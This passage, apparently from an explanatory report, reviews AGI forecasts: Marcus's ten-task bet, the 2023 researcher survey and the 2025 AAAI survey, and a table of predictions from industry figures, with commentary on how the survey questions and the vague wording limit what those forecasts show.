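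The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus's comment, written when Astra came out, that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet. Two of the tasks now look much closer. An OpenAI model turned the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable code in 17 hours, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The best systems can also learn the small grid games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are far simpler than most commercial video games.

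### Surveys and forecasts

In surveys, experts' forecasts for advanced AI depend heavily on the question asked. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

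An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. Researchers may have considered different obstacles for jobs than for tasks, but a gap that large is a good reason not to rely on either date. The survey also predates reasoning models.

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The question covered only current approaches, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect general AI soon from a new one. It is also hard to say whether the systems of late 2026, with their notes and retained reasoning, are scaled-up versions of the approaches of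 early 2025 or something new.

Individual forecasts differ in the same way. Khoja and Hiscott report the first four in the table, and Todd the last two.

| When | Who | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly as early as 2026 |
| September 2025 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in many fields | By the end of 2026 or 2027 |
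| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | AGI | About a decade away |
| October 2025 | Khoja | A public model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | "Could arrive in 5 years" |
| 2026 | Todd | AI that can automate AI research and development | About 25% before 2029 |

These forecasts all predate GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, so they can't show how those results affected people's views. Hassabis's wording is also vague enough to fit almost any probability.

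Khoja's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives a score, a threshold and two dates, although someone would have to grade new models by hand. Karpathy's timeline is much longer, but the two forecasts may not conflict. A model could score 95% on the ten abilities in 2028 and still need years of work before a firm would trust it with an office move.
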